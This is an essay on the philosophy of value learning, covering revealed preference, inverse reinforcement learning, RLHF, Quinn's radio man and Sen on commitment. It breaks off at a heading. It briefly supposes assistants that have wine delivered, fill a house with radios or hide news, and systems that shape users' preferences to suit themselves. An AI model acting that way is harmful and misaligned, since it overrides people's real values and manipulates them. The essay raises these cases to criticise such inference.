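# Preferences, reasons and commitments: what behaviour does and does not reveal about human values

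## Two accounts of human values, and how machines infer values from behaviour

Human values are the things people care about and the standards they try to live by, such as honesty, health or looking after one's parents. To find out what someone values, we can ask her or watch what she does. Economists have mostly watched, and many computer scientists have followed them. In value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research, a machine estimates what people value from their behaviour, feedback or words, then uses that estimate to act for them. Value learning is part of AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values.

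How well machines can infer values from behaviour depends on how values connect to choices, which two main accounts explain differently. On the preference account, to value something is to prefer it to the alternatives, and choices reveal preferences. On the reasons account, people form their preferences from reasons and values, and an observer who knows only the preference does not yet understand it. (A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action; a motivating reason is one the person acted on.) Which account is right makes no difference for most everyday choices. For example, someone who buys pears when plums are available probably likes pears better. The accounts disagree about people who sincerely hold a value but do not live by it.

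### Reading preferences off choices

A preference ranks one option over another, whatever the basis for the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces how economists came to tie preference to choice. They once explained decisions by the pleasure people hoped to get from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice alone, without mentioning mental states.

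This led to the notion of a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person chooses, as opposed to a stated preference, which she reports when asked. In the simplest version of revealed preference, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from a set of options that also contains Y. Most economists did not fully accept Samuelson's view, and people still disagree about whether preferences are states of mind or patterns in choices. The designer of a learning machine can leave that question open, since choices are the evidence either way.

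One attraction of the approach, as Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, is that it uses data a machine can actually get. He adds that it could help a machine respond sensibly in real time and avoid doing things that nobody wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases a safety proposal on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. In Russell's models, this uncertainty gives the machine reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off.

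### Building preferences from reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the opposing view in the alignment literature. It calls preference a *thin* concept because a preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. People mostly think in *thick* concepts, such as health, humour or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate a thing. In the paper's model of a decision, a person first evaluates the options under several thick concepts. She then forms a preference by weighing those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and acts on it.

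A record of people's choices leaves out their reasons, which matter as soon as circumstances change. Suppose two guests at a party both choose water over wine, one because she dislikes the taste of wine and the other because she has to drive. Their recorded choices are identical, but if both are offered a lift home, only the driver has a reason to change her order.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy poses a more direct problem for revealed preference. Erna, a polite dinner guest, can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and takes nothing. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. On the simplest rule, a chosen option is at least as good as any available alternative, so these two choices imply that Erna is indifferent between the apple and nothing. In fact, she would like the apple but does not want to take the last piece of fruit. A defender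 of the preference account can fix this by splitting the option in two, "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple when there is other fruit", but only someone who already knows about Erna's manners would think to do so.

This leaves open what can count as a reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include desires, along with judgements and acts of will, but some philosophers deny that a bare desire, a state that disposes a person to pursue something, gives her any reason to pursue it.

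### From choices to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function (a rule that gives each situation or action a number) and the machine works out how to behave so as to collect the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning runs the other way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In outline:

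1. The designer describes the situations a person can be in, the actions open to her, and what each action leads to.
2. The machine records what she does.
3. The designer supplies a choice model, an assumption about how what she values turns into what she does, errors included.
4. The machine searches for the reward function that, given the choice model, best explains the record.

Ng and Russell already saw that many reward functions fit the same record of behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal. They added rules of thumb for choosing one reward function.

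People are not optimal, so later work replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. The most common choice model in the field is the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical mechanics:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability that the person picks option c. U(c) is the utility of c, a number for how strongly she wants it. If the results of c are uncertain, expected utility replaces U(c). The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and exp is the exponential function. Each option's probability is its value of exp(β × U) divided by the sum of those values over all the options. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks what she values most. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility.

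Now take a woman called Mara, who has resolved not to drink on weekdays. Over two working weeks, ten evenings in all, she drinks on seven. With only two options the total cancels out, and an observer who applies the rule gets

P(drink) / P(abstain) = exp(β × [U(drink) − U(abstain)]) = 7/3

and so β × [U(drink) − U(abstain)] = ln(7/3), about 0.85. Set β to 1, as people often do for convenience, and the conclusion is that Mara prefers drinking, by 0.85. Her resolution appears nowhere in the result. A woman who never resolved anything, and simply fancies a glass of wine seven evenings in ten, gets exactly the same number.

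The 0.85 also depends on the choice of β, because the evenings determine only the *product* of β and the utility gap. With β at 0.5 the gap is 1.69, and with β at 2 it is 0.42. If β is negative, meaning that Mara tends to pick what she values less, the gap changes sign and the same ten evenings fit a woman who prefers to abstain. Researchers rule this out by assumption, and there are proofs about how much the inference depends on such assumptions. More data would not separate β from the gap. A thousand evenings at the same rate would cut the standard error of the estimate from roughly 0.7 to 0.07, but they would still determine only the product.

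In the standard set-up, the worth of a course of action is the sum of the rewards at each step, and each reward depends only on the situation and the action at that step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that a reward function of this kind cannot easily express something like the desire to keep a promise, unless the designer includes the relevant history in the description of the situation. For Mara's Tuesday evening, the designer would have to know to include what she resolved on Sunday. A utility function over whole histories avoids this limit but is far too flexible. For example, a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly the ten evenings Mara had, and zero to everything else, fits her behaviour perfectly but is useless for any other purpose.

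A defender of the preference account could reply more convincingly that the resolution is behaviour too. Mara presumably told someone about it or wrote it down, and either counts as evidence under Russell's third principle. This seems right, but the machine then has one statement from Sunday and seven evenings of behaviour that conflict with it. The Boltzmann rule doesn't specify how much weight the statement should get, so whoever sets up the model must decide.

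### Learning from human feedback

Developers of chat assistants use a relative of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It goes roughly like this:

1. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A human rater marks the one that better meets the developers' criteria. (Some developers now have another language model do the rating.)
3. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score.
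4. They adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

The Boltzmann rule is also used to fit the reward model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers and β is 1, the probability that a rater picks A is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). This is Mara's calculation with answers in place of evenings. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

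The raters' reasons are mostly preserved no better than Mara's, even though the raters are stating their preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) gives the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in this way. The company asked its raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal. Rejecting an answer lowers the same kind of number whether the rater objects to a lie or to rambling.

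### Preferentism in alignment research

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the family of views behind these methods *preferentist*, and break it into four theses:

1. Maximising the satisfaction of preferences, at least approximately, is a good model of human behaviour, and a utility or reward function can represent the preferences.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and people should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
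3. An AI system that serves one person should act so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

They present these as a cluster, and say that most approaches to alignment assume two or more. Mara's case shows why it helps to consider them separately. The estimate of 0.85 is fine as a forecast, giving a probability of about 70 per cent for a drink on the eleventh evening if nothing changes. But it does harm if an assistant follows the thesis about serving one person, treats the forecast as a goal, and has a bottle delivered every Tuesday.

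Economists have long known that choices reflect more than values, and they have ways to correct for this. Some discard choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction. Others "launder" preferences to correct for bias, or look to a person's preferences about her own preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every such correction brings in a judgement from outside the preference framework. If we discard Mara's seven evenings of drinking as lapses, she never drinks on weekdays, but if we discard the other three evenings as fits of guilt, she always does. Her choices don't settle which evenings to discard, so that decision has to come from somewhere else. Once someone has made it, a ranking can store the answer perfectly well.

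In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common preferentism is in practice. They started from four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that treat value alignment as a central concern. Two co-authors assessed each paper against thirteen questions. Of the 94 papers, 79 per cent neither define nor describe what they mean by values, 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values (9 per cent use principles), and 87 per cent rely on some form of utility maximisation.

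The 79 per cent is the least reliable of these figures. The two readers agreed 75.1 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, with a kappa of 0.221, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when one answer dominates, which partly explains this result. Agreement was higher on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, at 85.5 per cent with a kappa of 0.467. The 87 per cent is largely due to the sample, since utility maximisation is built into the method of the four starting papers, as Smart and colleagues note. The figures therefore describe one large and influential part of the field, where the habit of putting preferences where values should be looks well established.

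Gabriel lists six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interest or well-being, and values. A system is aligned with values, in his sense, if it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

### Where the inference goes wrong

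Mara seems to be acting intentionally against her own judgement of what is best. Philosophers call this akrasia, from the Greek for lack of self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* follows the usual practice of treating akrasia and weakness of will as the same thing. A few philosophers distinguish them, and Mara's case shows why they might. If at seven o'clock she talks herself into thinking that a drink would be best tonight, she breaks her resolution without acting against her judgement.

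A commitment is a standing stance that something is to count as a reason in one's life. Mara's resolution is a small commitment that makes the mere fact that it is Tuesday count against opening the bottle. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Ruth Chang each use the word more narrowly. An ideal is a picture of how to live or who to be that a person uses to judge her own desires. Some commitments and ideals are deep enough to give a person identity-structuring reasons. She has these reasons because of who she takes herself to be, for example a nurse or a Quaker, and could not drop them without changing that self-understanding.

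*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes human behaviour as incomplete evidence about underlying intentions and values. That is true, but "incomplete" conflates three different problems.

Sometimes a person acts on a value and the observer misreads it. Erna acted on her manners, but the simple rule implied that she was indifferent to apples. Edelman and colleagues give a more serious example, in which someone puts career before relationships and the behaviour looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. In such cases the value did shape the behaviour, so an observer with more context, or a better description of the options, might be able to identify it.

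Sometimes a person holds a value and does not act on it, like Mara on seven evenings out of ten. More context about her drinking will not reveal her resolution, so the observer needs a choice model that allows for lapses, or another kind of evidence. Much current work assumes that people act on their values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, treats values more carefully than most of the papers in the review, and gives each value its own component of the reward. But its method is for agents whose behaviour is guided primarily by their values, which does not describe Mara on most weekdays.

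Sometimes a person has no settled value for a machine to infer. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons have no fixed weights before a decision, and that a person assigns the weights while deciding. If he is right, someone in the middle of a hard decision may not yet have the preference a machine is trying to learn, in which case no record of her past behaviour could reveal it. The machine may also influence the preference she forms. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems, so preferences measured during that process can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If we judge systems only by whether they satisfy preferences, we cannot distinguish one that serves people well from one that trains them to want what it supplies.

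## The man who turns on radios, and whether desires give reasons

On seven of her ten evenings, Mara's behaviour did not show a value she held. Behaviour can also mislead in the opposite way, when someone regularly does something without valuing anything about it. The standard example comes from the moral philosopher Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). Quinn imagines that whenever he sees that a nearby radio is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else, or for any other purpose, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on.

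Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, describe the man as acting intentionally and using what he believes, so his behaviour is more than a reflex. He will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, and stay out if he thinks they are wired with explosives.

Quinn's argument goes like this:

1. The man has a disposition to turn on any radio that he sees is off.
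2. Nothing else belongs to the state. He has no further aim, and no liking for radios that are on.
3. The disposition causes him to turn on a particular radio, so it helps to explain what he does.
4. A reason in favour of an action has to do more than explain it. It has to make the action sensible, at least to some small degree.
5. The mere fact that someone is set to head in a certain direction does not make it sensible to go there.
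6. So the disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one.

Quinn thinks the man would need to believe that turning on the radio leads to something good or away from something bad. Quinn says he is not sure whether the bare disposition counts as a desire, but he is sure that it cannot give reasons.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which Quinn treats as obvious. Smithies and Weiss try to support it by proposing that a person has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for her to believe, on reflection, that she has one. (They mean reasons that bear on what is rational given the information she has, not on what an all-knowing adviser would recommend.) The radio man fails this test in two ways. He cannot discover his disposition by reflection, and has to infer it from watching himself, as a machine watching him would. And once he has discovered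 it, the fact that he keeps doing something does not count in favour of doing it. Some philosophers would deny that reasons must be open to reflection in this way, but the second point is convincing without that general principle.

### The reward a learner would infer

Suppose the man comes across 100 silent radios in a month and turns on 98. The Boltzmann rule gives

β × [U(on) − U(off)] = ln(98/2), about 3.89.

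The fitted value for Mara's drinking was 0.85. If β is the same for both people, the learner estimates that the gap between radio on and radio off is more than four times the gap between drinking and abstaining. If the man had turned on all 100 radios, the best-fitting gap would have no upper limit. And if he regularly lets his dinner go cold to turn on a radio upstairs, the learner will rank turning on the radio above eating a hot dinner.

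Like Mara's 0.85, this number predicts behaviour well but would be a bad goal for an assistant. If the reward attaches to radios being on, an assistant that pursues it fills the house with radios and leaves them playing. If the reward attaches to the act of turning them on, the assistant keeps switching them off so that the man can turn them on again. In a model that treats each choice separately, the record is consistent with both rewards. Nothing in Quinn's description suggests that either outcome would do the man any good.

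The radio man may be imaginary, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) raises the same problem with an ordinary stutter. On the most widely held theory of desire, the action-based theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. On the simplest version, a woman who tends to stutter therefore desires to stutter. Defenders repair the theory by defining desire as a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring the thing about, a version that the philosopher Michael Smith has set out clearly. This excludes the stutter but not the radio man, whose beliefs guide him from room to room. A designer of a learning machine faces the same difficulty. She can leave stutters off the list of actions, but she can't exclude turning on a radio on the same grounds, because it is as deliberate as pouring a drink.

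### Desires as the source of reasons

The view Quinn attacks goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Copp and Sobel (2002), in *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, distinguish two claims now called "Humean". The claim about motivation is that beliefs only represent how things are, so no one is moved to act without a desire. The claim about justification is that a person has a reason, other things being equal, to do whatever would help fulfil her desires, and that she has no reasons from any other source.

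The claim about motivation is easier to accept. Nora wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge. When she opens the door and finds none, she gives up the belief but still wants milk, so she goes to the shop. Philosophers call this difference between beliefs and desires a difference in "direction of fit". On this picture, she needs both the belief and the desire to act, because the belief is about where the milk is and the desire makes its location matter to her.

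Donald Davidson gave the most influential modern account of how the two combine. On his account, we explain why Nora went to the shop by citing a "pro-attitude", his broad term for wants, urges, ideals and the like, and her belief that going to the shop is a way to satisfy it. The radio man appears to fit this pattern, since he has something like a pro-attitude towards turning on radios and believes that pressing this switch will turn on this radio. But Davidson also required the explanation to show something the agent saw, or thought he saw, in the action, and the radio man sees nothing in turning on radios.

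The preference account of value depends more on the claim about justification than on the claim about motivation. An economist who only wants to predict sales needs neither. But the thesis that an assistant should satisfy a person's preferences makes most sense if her wanting something is enough to give her a reason to have it. Quinn's case directly challenges that assumption.

### Reasons before desires

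Elizabeth Anscombe had raised a related problem in the 1950s. Suppose someone says he wants a saucer of mud, and when we ask what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thought we couldn't understand him. If he says he likes the rich smell of river mud, we can make sense of the want, because he has told us what he sees in it. Anscombe also wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and the radio man certainly tries. But her mud example suggests that to understand a want, we must also know what the person finds desirable in its object.

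T. M. Scanlon developed this into a theory of desire. He had once assumed that a person who wants something has a reason to pursue it, but came to think he had the relation almost exactly backwards. In his preferred sense of "desire", a person desires something when her attention keeps returning to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of it. His example is a man who keeps reading computer advertisements and noticing features of the new models that strike him as reasons to buy one. A person can have such a desire without being convinced by these apparent reasons. A cigarette can seem to an ex-smoker to have something in its favour even though she believes she has no good reason to smoke it. Scanlon thinks even thirst works this way, since the thirsty person is moved to drink because relief seems to her to be a reason to. The radio man, by contrast, has an urge to turn on radios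 but sees no reason to do it.

Joseph Raz similarly held that people want things because of what they think is good about them. This view is appealing partly because it explains why a desire can end when the good thing disappears. A walker wants to climb a hill for the view, hears that the summit is in fog, and no longer wants to go. Nothing anyone told the radio man about radios would stop him wanting to turn them on, because no fact about them attracted him. A learner that knew the walker's reason could predict that she would stay at home on foggy days, just as it could predict which of the two guests drinking water would change her order.

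Tanyi's *Reason and Desire* sets out an argument, based on this picture, that desires do not themselves provide reasons. According to the argument, desires rest on reasons and pass on the force of those reasons without adding any of their own. If a man with toothache wants to see a dentist, the toothache is his reason to go, and it would be odd for him to count his wanting to go as a second reason.

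### Humean replies

Copp and Sobel think the radio case seems stronger than it is because Quinn leaves out so much. If the man's arm simply shoots out when he passes a radio and his fingers close on the knob, that isn't a desire, and a Humean doesn't have to say it is. But if he also thinks about radios when none are near, plans how to reach them, and objects when someone blocks his way, they find it as natural to credit him with a desire as to say that an infant wants its mother to cuddle it. Infants and cats want things without having the concept of a reason or thinking that what they want is good.

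Copp and Sobel also try adding Scanlon's ingredient to the case of the man whose arm shoots out. They imagine that he keeps thinking it would be pleasant if every radio nearby were on. To them, this sounds like a second symptom. He might deny wanting the radios on and see a doctor about the thoughts.

Both points count heavily against Scanlon's account of what a desire is, but less against Quinn's conclusion, which was about reasons. Cuddling comforts the infant, and that counts in favour of cuddling whether or not the infant can think so. The radio man who plans gets no comfort from radios, and more planning would not change that.

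Heathwood counts Mark Schroeder among the philosophers who trace reasons to desires. Schroeder responds to cases like this by doubting the judgment that someone has no reason at all. People often say "there's no reason to do that" when they mean that no reason is worth mentioning. A woman who says there is no reason to drive forty miles for a newspaper isn't denying that she would get a newspaper. The radio man might then have a reason so slight that almost anything outweighs it. Quinn anticipated something like this, since he stipulates that turning on some of the radios has no downside. Even a slight reason would then make turning on those radios sensible, but to most people it still looks pointless.

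Schroeder's own theory of desire also requires more than a disposition to act. Considerations must strike the person as salient, and their salience must move her to act. Smithies and Weiss reply that the thought of radios upstairs could grab the man's attention and lead him to go up there even if he felt nothing for the radios.

Neil Sinhababu, among the most thorough of today's Humeans, defends a strong form of the claim about motivation in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), including the thesis that nobody acts without a desire. In his theory, desire has an emotional side, so someone who wants something takes pleasure in the thought of having it and dislikes the thought of going without. This gives the Humean a good answer to Quinn. If the radio man feels neither, he lacks what ordinarily goes with wanting. If he delights in the thought of a house full of playing radios, he is eccentric,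 but it no longer seems obvious that he has no reason to turn them on. *Reflective Efficacy* (Bagnoli 2018) objects that a theory this reductive cannot account for deliberation or for a person's authority over her own actions. When Mara asks herself at seven o'clock whether to open the bottle, she seems to be doing more than finding out which of two desires is stronger.

Michael Smith is harder to place. Heathwood lists him with the philosophers who trace reasons to desires, and Smithies and Weiss list him with the opponents. Both have a point, because he is a Humean about motivation but thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. Roughly, she would have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and have deliberated well, which includes making her desires coherent. This resembles one of Gabriel's six targets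 for an AI system, the preferences a person would have if she were informed and rational.

The radio man's urge would probably fail this test, because it is connected to nothing else he cares about and a more coherent version of him would advise him to ignore it. But the result depends on what "fully rational" includes. If it means only being informed and consistent, a harmless, isolated urge could pass, because it conflicts with nothing. If it also means recognising what is worth wanting, the urge fails, but the test then depends on a judgement about value, which brings Smith's view much closer to Quinn's. In either case, a learner could not apply the test by extrapolating from the man's record, which contains 98 switched-on radios and no information about what he would think of them on reflection.

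Smith later gave a more direct diagnosis, which is that the man would not *like* the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss think this is close to the truth, but that liking the result is the wrong test. Someone can feel drawn to retirement and then find it dull. A firefighter may feel obliged to go into a burning building and expect no enjoyment from it. Smithies and Weiss think what counts is the attraction a person feels beforehand, which she can know about when she decides.

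### Feeling like it

In *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, Ruth Chang defends a "hybrid" view between the two camps, on which some reasons come from facts about the thing wanted and others from the wanting itself. Her main evidence is the everyday experience of feeling like doing something. A woman with two equally good ways to walk home might take the one by the river because she feels like it, without thinking it is better. She seems to act for a reason, and it is hard to find one other than the feeling.

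Cases like the walk home challenge both premises of the argument that Tanyi sets out. If a desire can be a felt attraction with no reason behind it, then not every desire rests on reasons. And if it can settle a choice between options that are otherwise equal, then it adds something. Tanyi has examined the tie-breaking cases in detail and thinks the challenge holds up, though he considers one reply promising. The reply is that a background reason may determine when a desire should count, for example that it is good to please oneself when nothing else is at stake. The desire would then matter only because of that background reason. He thinks this answers the challenge partially at best.

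Even the leading reasons-first writers don't entirely rule out that desires give reasons. Scanlon allowed that they might in "special, rather trivial cases", and Raz called wants "very peculiar reasons". So the disagreement with Chang is partly about how much of life such cases cover. Choosing a sandwich or a film, for example, may depend on little besides what a person wants.

Smithies and Weiss go further than Chang. They hold that all basic desires, which a person does not have for some further reason, supply reasons, because a basic desire just is a disposition to feel attracted or averse. They accept the awkward consequence that the man in Davidson's example, who has a yen to drink a can of paint, thereby has a reason to drink it, though the prospect of being sick gives him a far stronger reason not to. Jonathan Dancy responds to such cases that wanting to do something silly doesn't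 make it any less silly. Shaw (2020), in *Do Affective Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, doubts that the conscious feel of attraction explains its importance, and looks instead to the function of such experiences.

Chang's view creates a problem for a learner, whoever is right about the paint. A second man might turn on exactly the same radios as the radio man, but because he feels like it. Unlike the radio man, he has a reason on Chang's view, if a trivial one, and he might be a little disappointed to find a radio he couldn't reach. Because both men turn on the same radios, the learner gives them the same reward function.

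Feeling can also occur without action. Galen Strawson describes imaginary creatures that could never act but would feel pleasure and displeasure at how things turned out, and he thinks they would have desires. A supporter of the action-based theory will deny that they would. If Strawson is right, a creature could have many desires but no behaviour for a learner to study.

### Reasons people give afterwards

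Both camps assume that people's reasons help to produce their actions, but some psychologists doubt this. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people use reasoning mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and that they often find the reasons they give only after they have acted. If so, a learner that collects people's reasons may be collecting justifications that played no part in their actions. The radio man, for example, might sincerely say that he turns on radios to catch the news, even though he came up with that reason afterwards.

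Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that reasons can still be the right thing for a learner to track, even if they don't typically cause actions. They want a system that infers *justified bases* for action and then acts on them, and a reason can justify an action it did not cause. This seems right for an assistant, which should do what the person could endorse. It is less useful for predicting what the person will do, since a justification that came after one act may have no influence on the next. Some justifications are also poor targets even for an assistant. If the radio man says he wants the news but walks off as soon as the newsreader starts, the assistant should use that behaviour to check what he says.

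People can be wrong about their reasons in less bizarre ways. Copp and Sobel borrow an example from Smith in which a vain man walks out of his way to buy his newspaper at a stand with a mirror. He goes there to look at himself, but would sincerely deny it. Comparing his route with the shorter ones he passed up might reveal more about his motive than interviewing him would.

An interview can also fail for the opposite reason. Ebels-Duggan (2017) argues in *Beyond Words* that people often have good reasons they can't put into words. One student believes that Shakespeare is great because his name is on a list of great writers. Another has read the plays and come to love them, but neither she nor her teacher can fully say what makes them great. Ebels-Duggan thinks the second student has the better grounds, and that love for a particular person is similar. The second student might sound like the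 radio man if pressed for an explanation, but she has found something valuable in the plays, while he finds nothing valuable in the radios.

### How far the case reaches

Philosophers disagree about what the radio man lacks. Quinn would add a thought of something good, Scanlon an apparent reason, Smith a liking for the result, and Smithies and Weiss a feeling of attraction. Copp and Sobel would add more dispositions, such as planning and protesting. Of these additions, only the dispositions consist largely of things a learner could watch him do. Even if they were enough to give him a desire, and Schroeder is right that the desire would give him some tiny reason, it would not follow that he *values* radios being on, because he could lose the disposition to turn them on overnight and have nothing to regret.

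The case therefore shows that a disposition to choose something, however strong, is not sufficient for valuing it. Desires may still matter, because Quinn removed from the example everything that normally comes with wanting. A thirsty woman has a dry mouth and looks forward to a drink, and an assistant that ignored her wish for water until she explained why water is valuable would serve her badly. People seldom act as the radio man does, so regular choices are usually decent evidence of what someone likes or cares about. But a learner that only saw him turn on 98 radios could not tell whether he cared about any of them.

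## Acting against one's own preference: Sen on commitment

When Erna politely left the last apple, an observer could easily have misread the value she was acting on. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen built much of his criticism of economic theory on cases like hers.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected to a habit among economists of defining a person's utility by her revealed preferences. On that definition, a miser and a woman who gives away everything she owns both maximise their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen thought it was too much to expect a single ranking to describe a person's interests, her idea of what she should do, and her actual choices. The rational fool of the title is someone who has only one ranking for all three.

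### Sympathy and commitment

Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace Sen's argument to a distinction between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, a person hears that a government tortures its prisoners. If the news makes her ill, her concern is sympathy, because the prisoners' suffering lowers her own welfare. If she feels no worse herself but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it, her concern is commitment. Sen remarks that acting from sympathy is in one sense egoistic, since it can relieve the person's own distress.

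Sympathy need not lead to action. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, finds two kinds in Sen's text, one that consists of a feeling and one that moves a person to act. A woman who feels sick at the news but does nothing has only the feeling, and her behaviour would not reveal it.

Sen's definition of commitment is narrower than the one used so far, which doesn't require any sacrifice. As *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* explains, he defines committed action as choosing something that the person believes will leave her worse off than an available alternative. An act that is also best for her still counts if she would have done it in at least some circumstances where it wasn't. For example, a nurse who enjoys visiting a former patient acts from commitment if she would also have gone on a day when she dreaded it. Unless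 such a day comes, we can't tell from a record of her visits whether she acts from commitment.

Suppose two women each give £20 a month to a campaign against torture, one from sympathy and the other from commitment. A learning algorithm given only the payments would assign them the same reward function. But if an assistant then filters reports of torture out of their news, it spares the sympathetic donor some distress, and she may stop giving. The filter doesn't make the committed donor any more comfortable, and it hides news she wants to act on.

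Sen also tells a story about two boys, here called Adam and Ben, who find two apples, one large and one small. Adam tells Ben to choose, and Ben at once takes the large apple. Adam complains that this is unfair. Ben asks which one Adam would have taken, and Adam says the small one, of course. Ben then asks why Adam is complaining, since the small apple is the one he got.

Like a strict believer in revealed preference, Ben reasons that Adam would have chosen the small apple, so he must prefer it and has what he wants. Sen points out that if Adam had been ready to take the small apple out of sympathy, he would have lost nothing, because Ben's pleasure would have made up for it. Adam's anger suggests commitment instead. Peacock, in the *Introduction* to a book on Sen's idea of commitment, rightly says the example leaves much unclear. Adam may have made his offer because he expected Ben to return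 the courtesy and leave him the large apple.

Sen proposed allowing each person several rankings, and a ranking of those rankings, which he called a meta-ranking. Adam ranks the large apple first for eating and the small one first for taking, and he may think it better to act on the second ranking. A meta-ranking can also express wishes about one's own tastes, such as wishing one liked vegetarian food more.

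A meta-ranking is hard to learn from choices. Leaving out ties, three options allow six rankings, and there are 720 ways to put six rankings in order. Even a complete set of consistent choices among the options reveals only the ranking the person acts on, not whether she is proud of it or would gladly swap it for another.

### One apple or two

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen turned the polite guest into a formal problem for the theory of choice. His version replaces Erna's orange with a second apple. The guest faces two menus:

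- One apple in the basket: {going without, apple 1}. She goes without.
- Two apples in the basket: {going without, apple 1, apple 2}. She takes apple 1.

These choices break a condition that Sen had named α (alpha) in earlier work. It requires that an option a person would choose from a large menu is also one she would choose from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest chooses apple 1 from the menu of three but not from the menu of two. The condition sounds undeniable, in the same way that the best chess player in the world must also be the best in her own country.

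No ranking of the bare options can produce both choices:

1. Suppose the guest has a ranking and is willing to choose any option that is at the top of it, ties included.
2. With one apple in the basket she is willing only to go without, so she ranks going without strictly above apple 1.
3. With two apples she takes apple 1 and is not willing to go without, so she ranks apple 1 strictly above going without.
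4. She cannot do both.

Under the simplest rule for revealed preference, Erna's choices led to no contradiction because they counted as indifference. Indifference cannot explain the guest's behaviour here, because an indifferent guest would sometimes take the last apple.

A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule allows for noise, so it will always return an answer. Suppose the guest goes to 20 dinners with one apple in the basket and takes it at one of them, and to 20 dinners with two apples and takes one at 18 of them. If β is 1, each apple counts as a separate option and taking no apple has a utility of zero, the utility of an apple that best fits all 40 dinners is about −0.45, which implies that she slightly dislikes apples. The learner predicts that she will take the last apple 39 per cent of the time and one of two apples 56 per cent of the time, but the true figures are 5 and 90 per cent.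 More dinners in the same proportions would make the estimate of −0.45 more certain without improving the predictions.

Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In his other example, someone would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option reverses her choice, as the second apple did for the dinner guest, but it does so because it changes what she knows about the acquaintance, rather than because of manners. She would probably also stay at home if a friend told her about the cocaine and the acquaintance offered only tea, whereas news about the host would not normally change what the dinner guest thinks of taking the last apple.

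Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, try to repair the standard theory by adding a list of forbidden choices, each of which pairs a menu with an option that a norm rules out. For the dinner guest, the one forbidden choice is taking apple 1 when it is the only apple. Her choice must rank at least as high as every *permitted* option, but forbidden options can rank higher. When the basket holds one apple, she is permitted only to go without, so her choice reveals nothing about her taste for apples. A ranking that puts both apples above going without now fits her choices from both menus.

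Bossert and Suzumura prove exactly which patterns of choice fit a given list of norms, so a person's behaviour can still be inconsistent once somebody has supplied the list. But they place almost no restrictions on the norms. A learner that could write its own list could forbid, in each choice, every option the person had turned down, and then any behaviour would count as consistent.

### Hausman and the wider sense of "preference"

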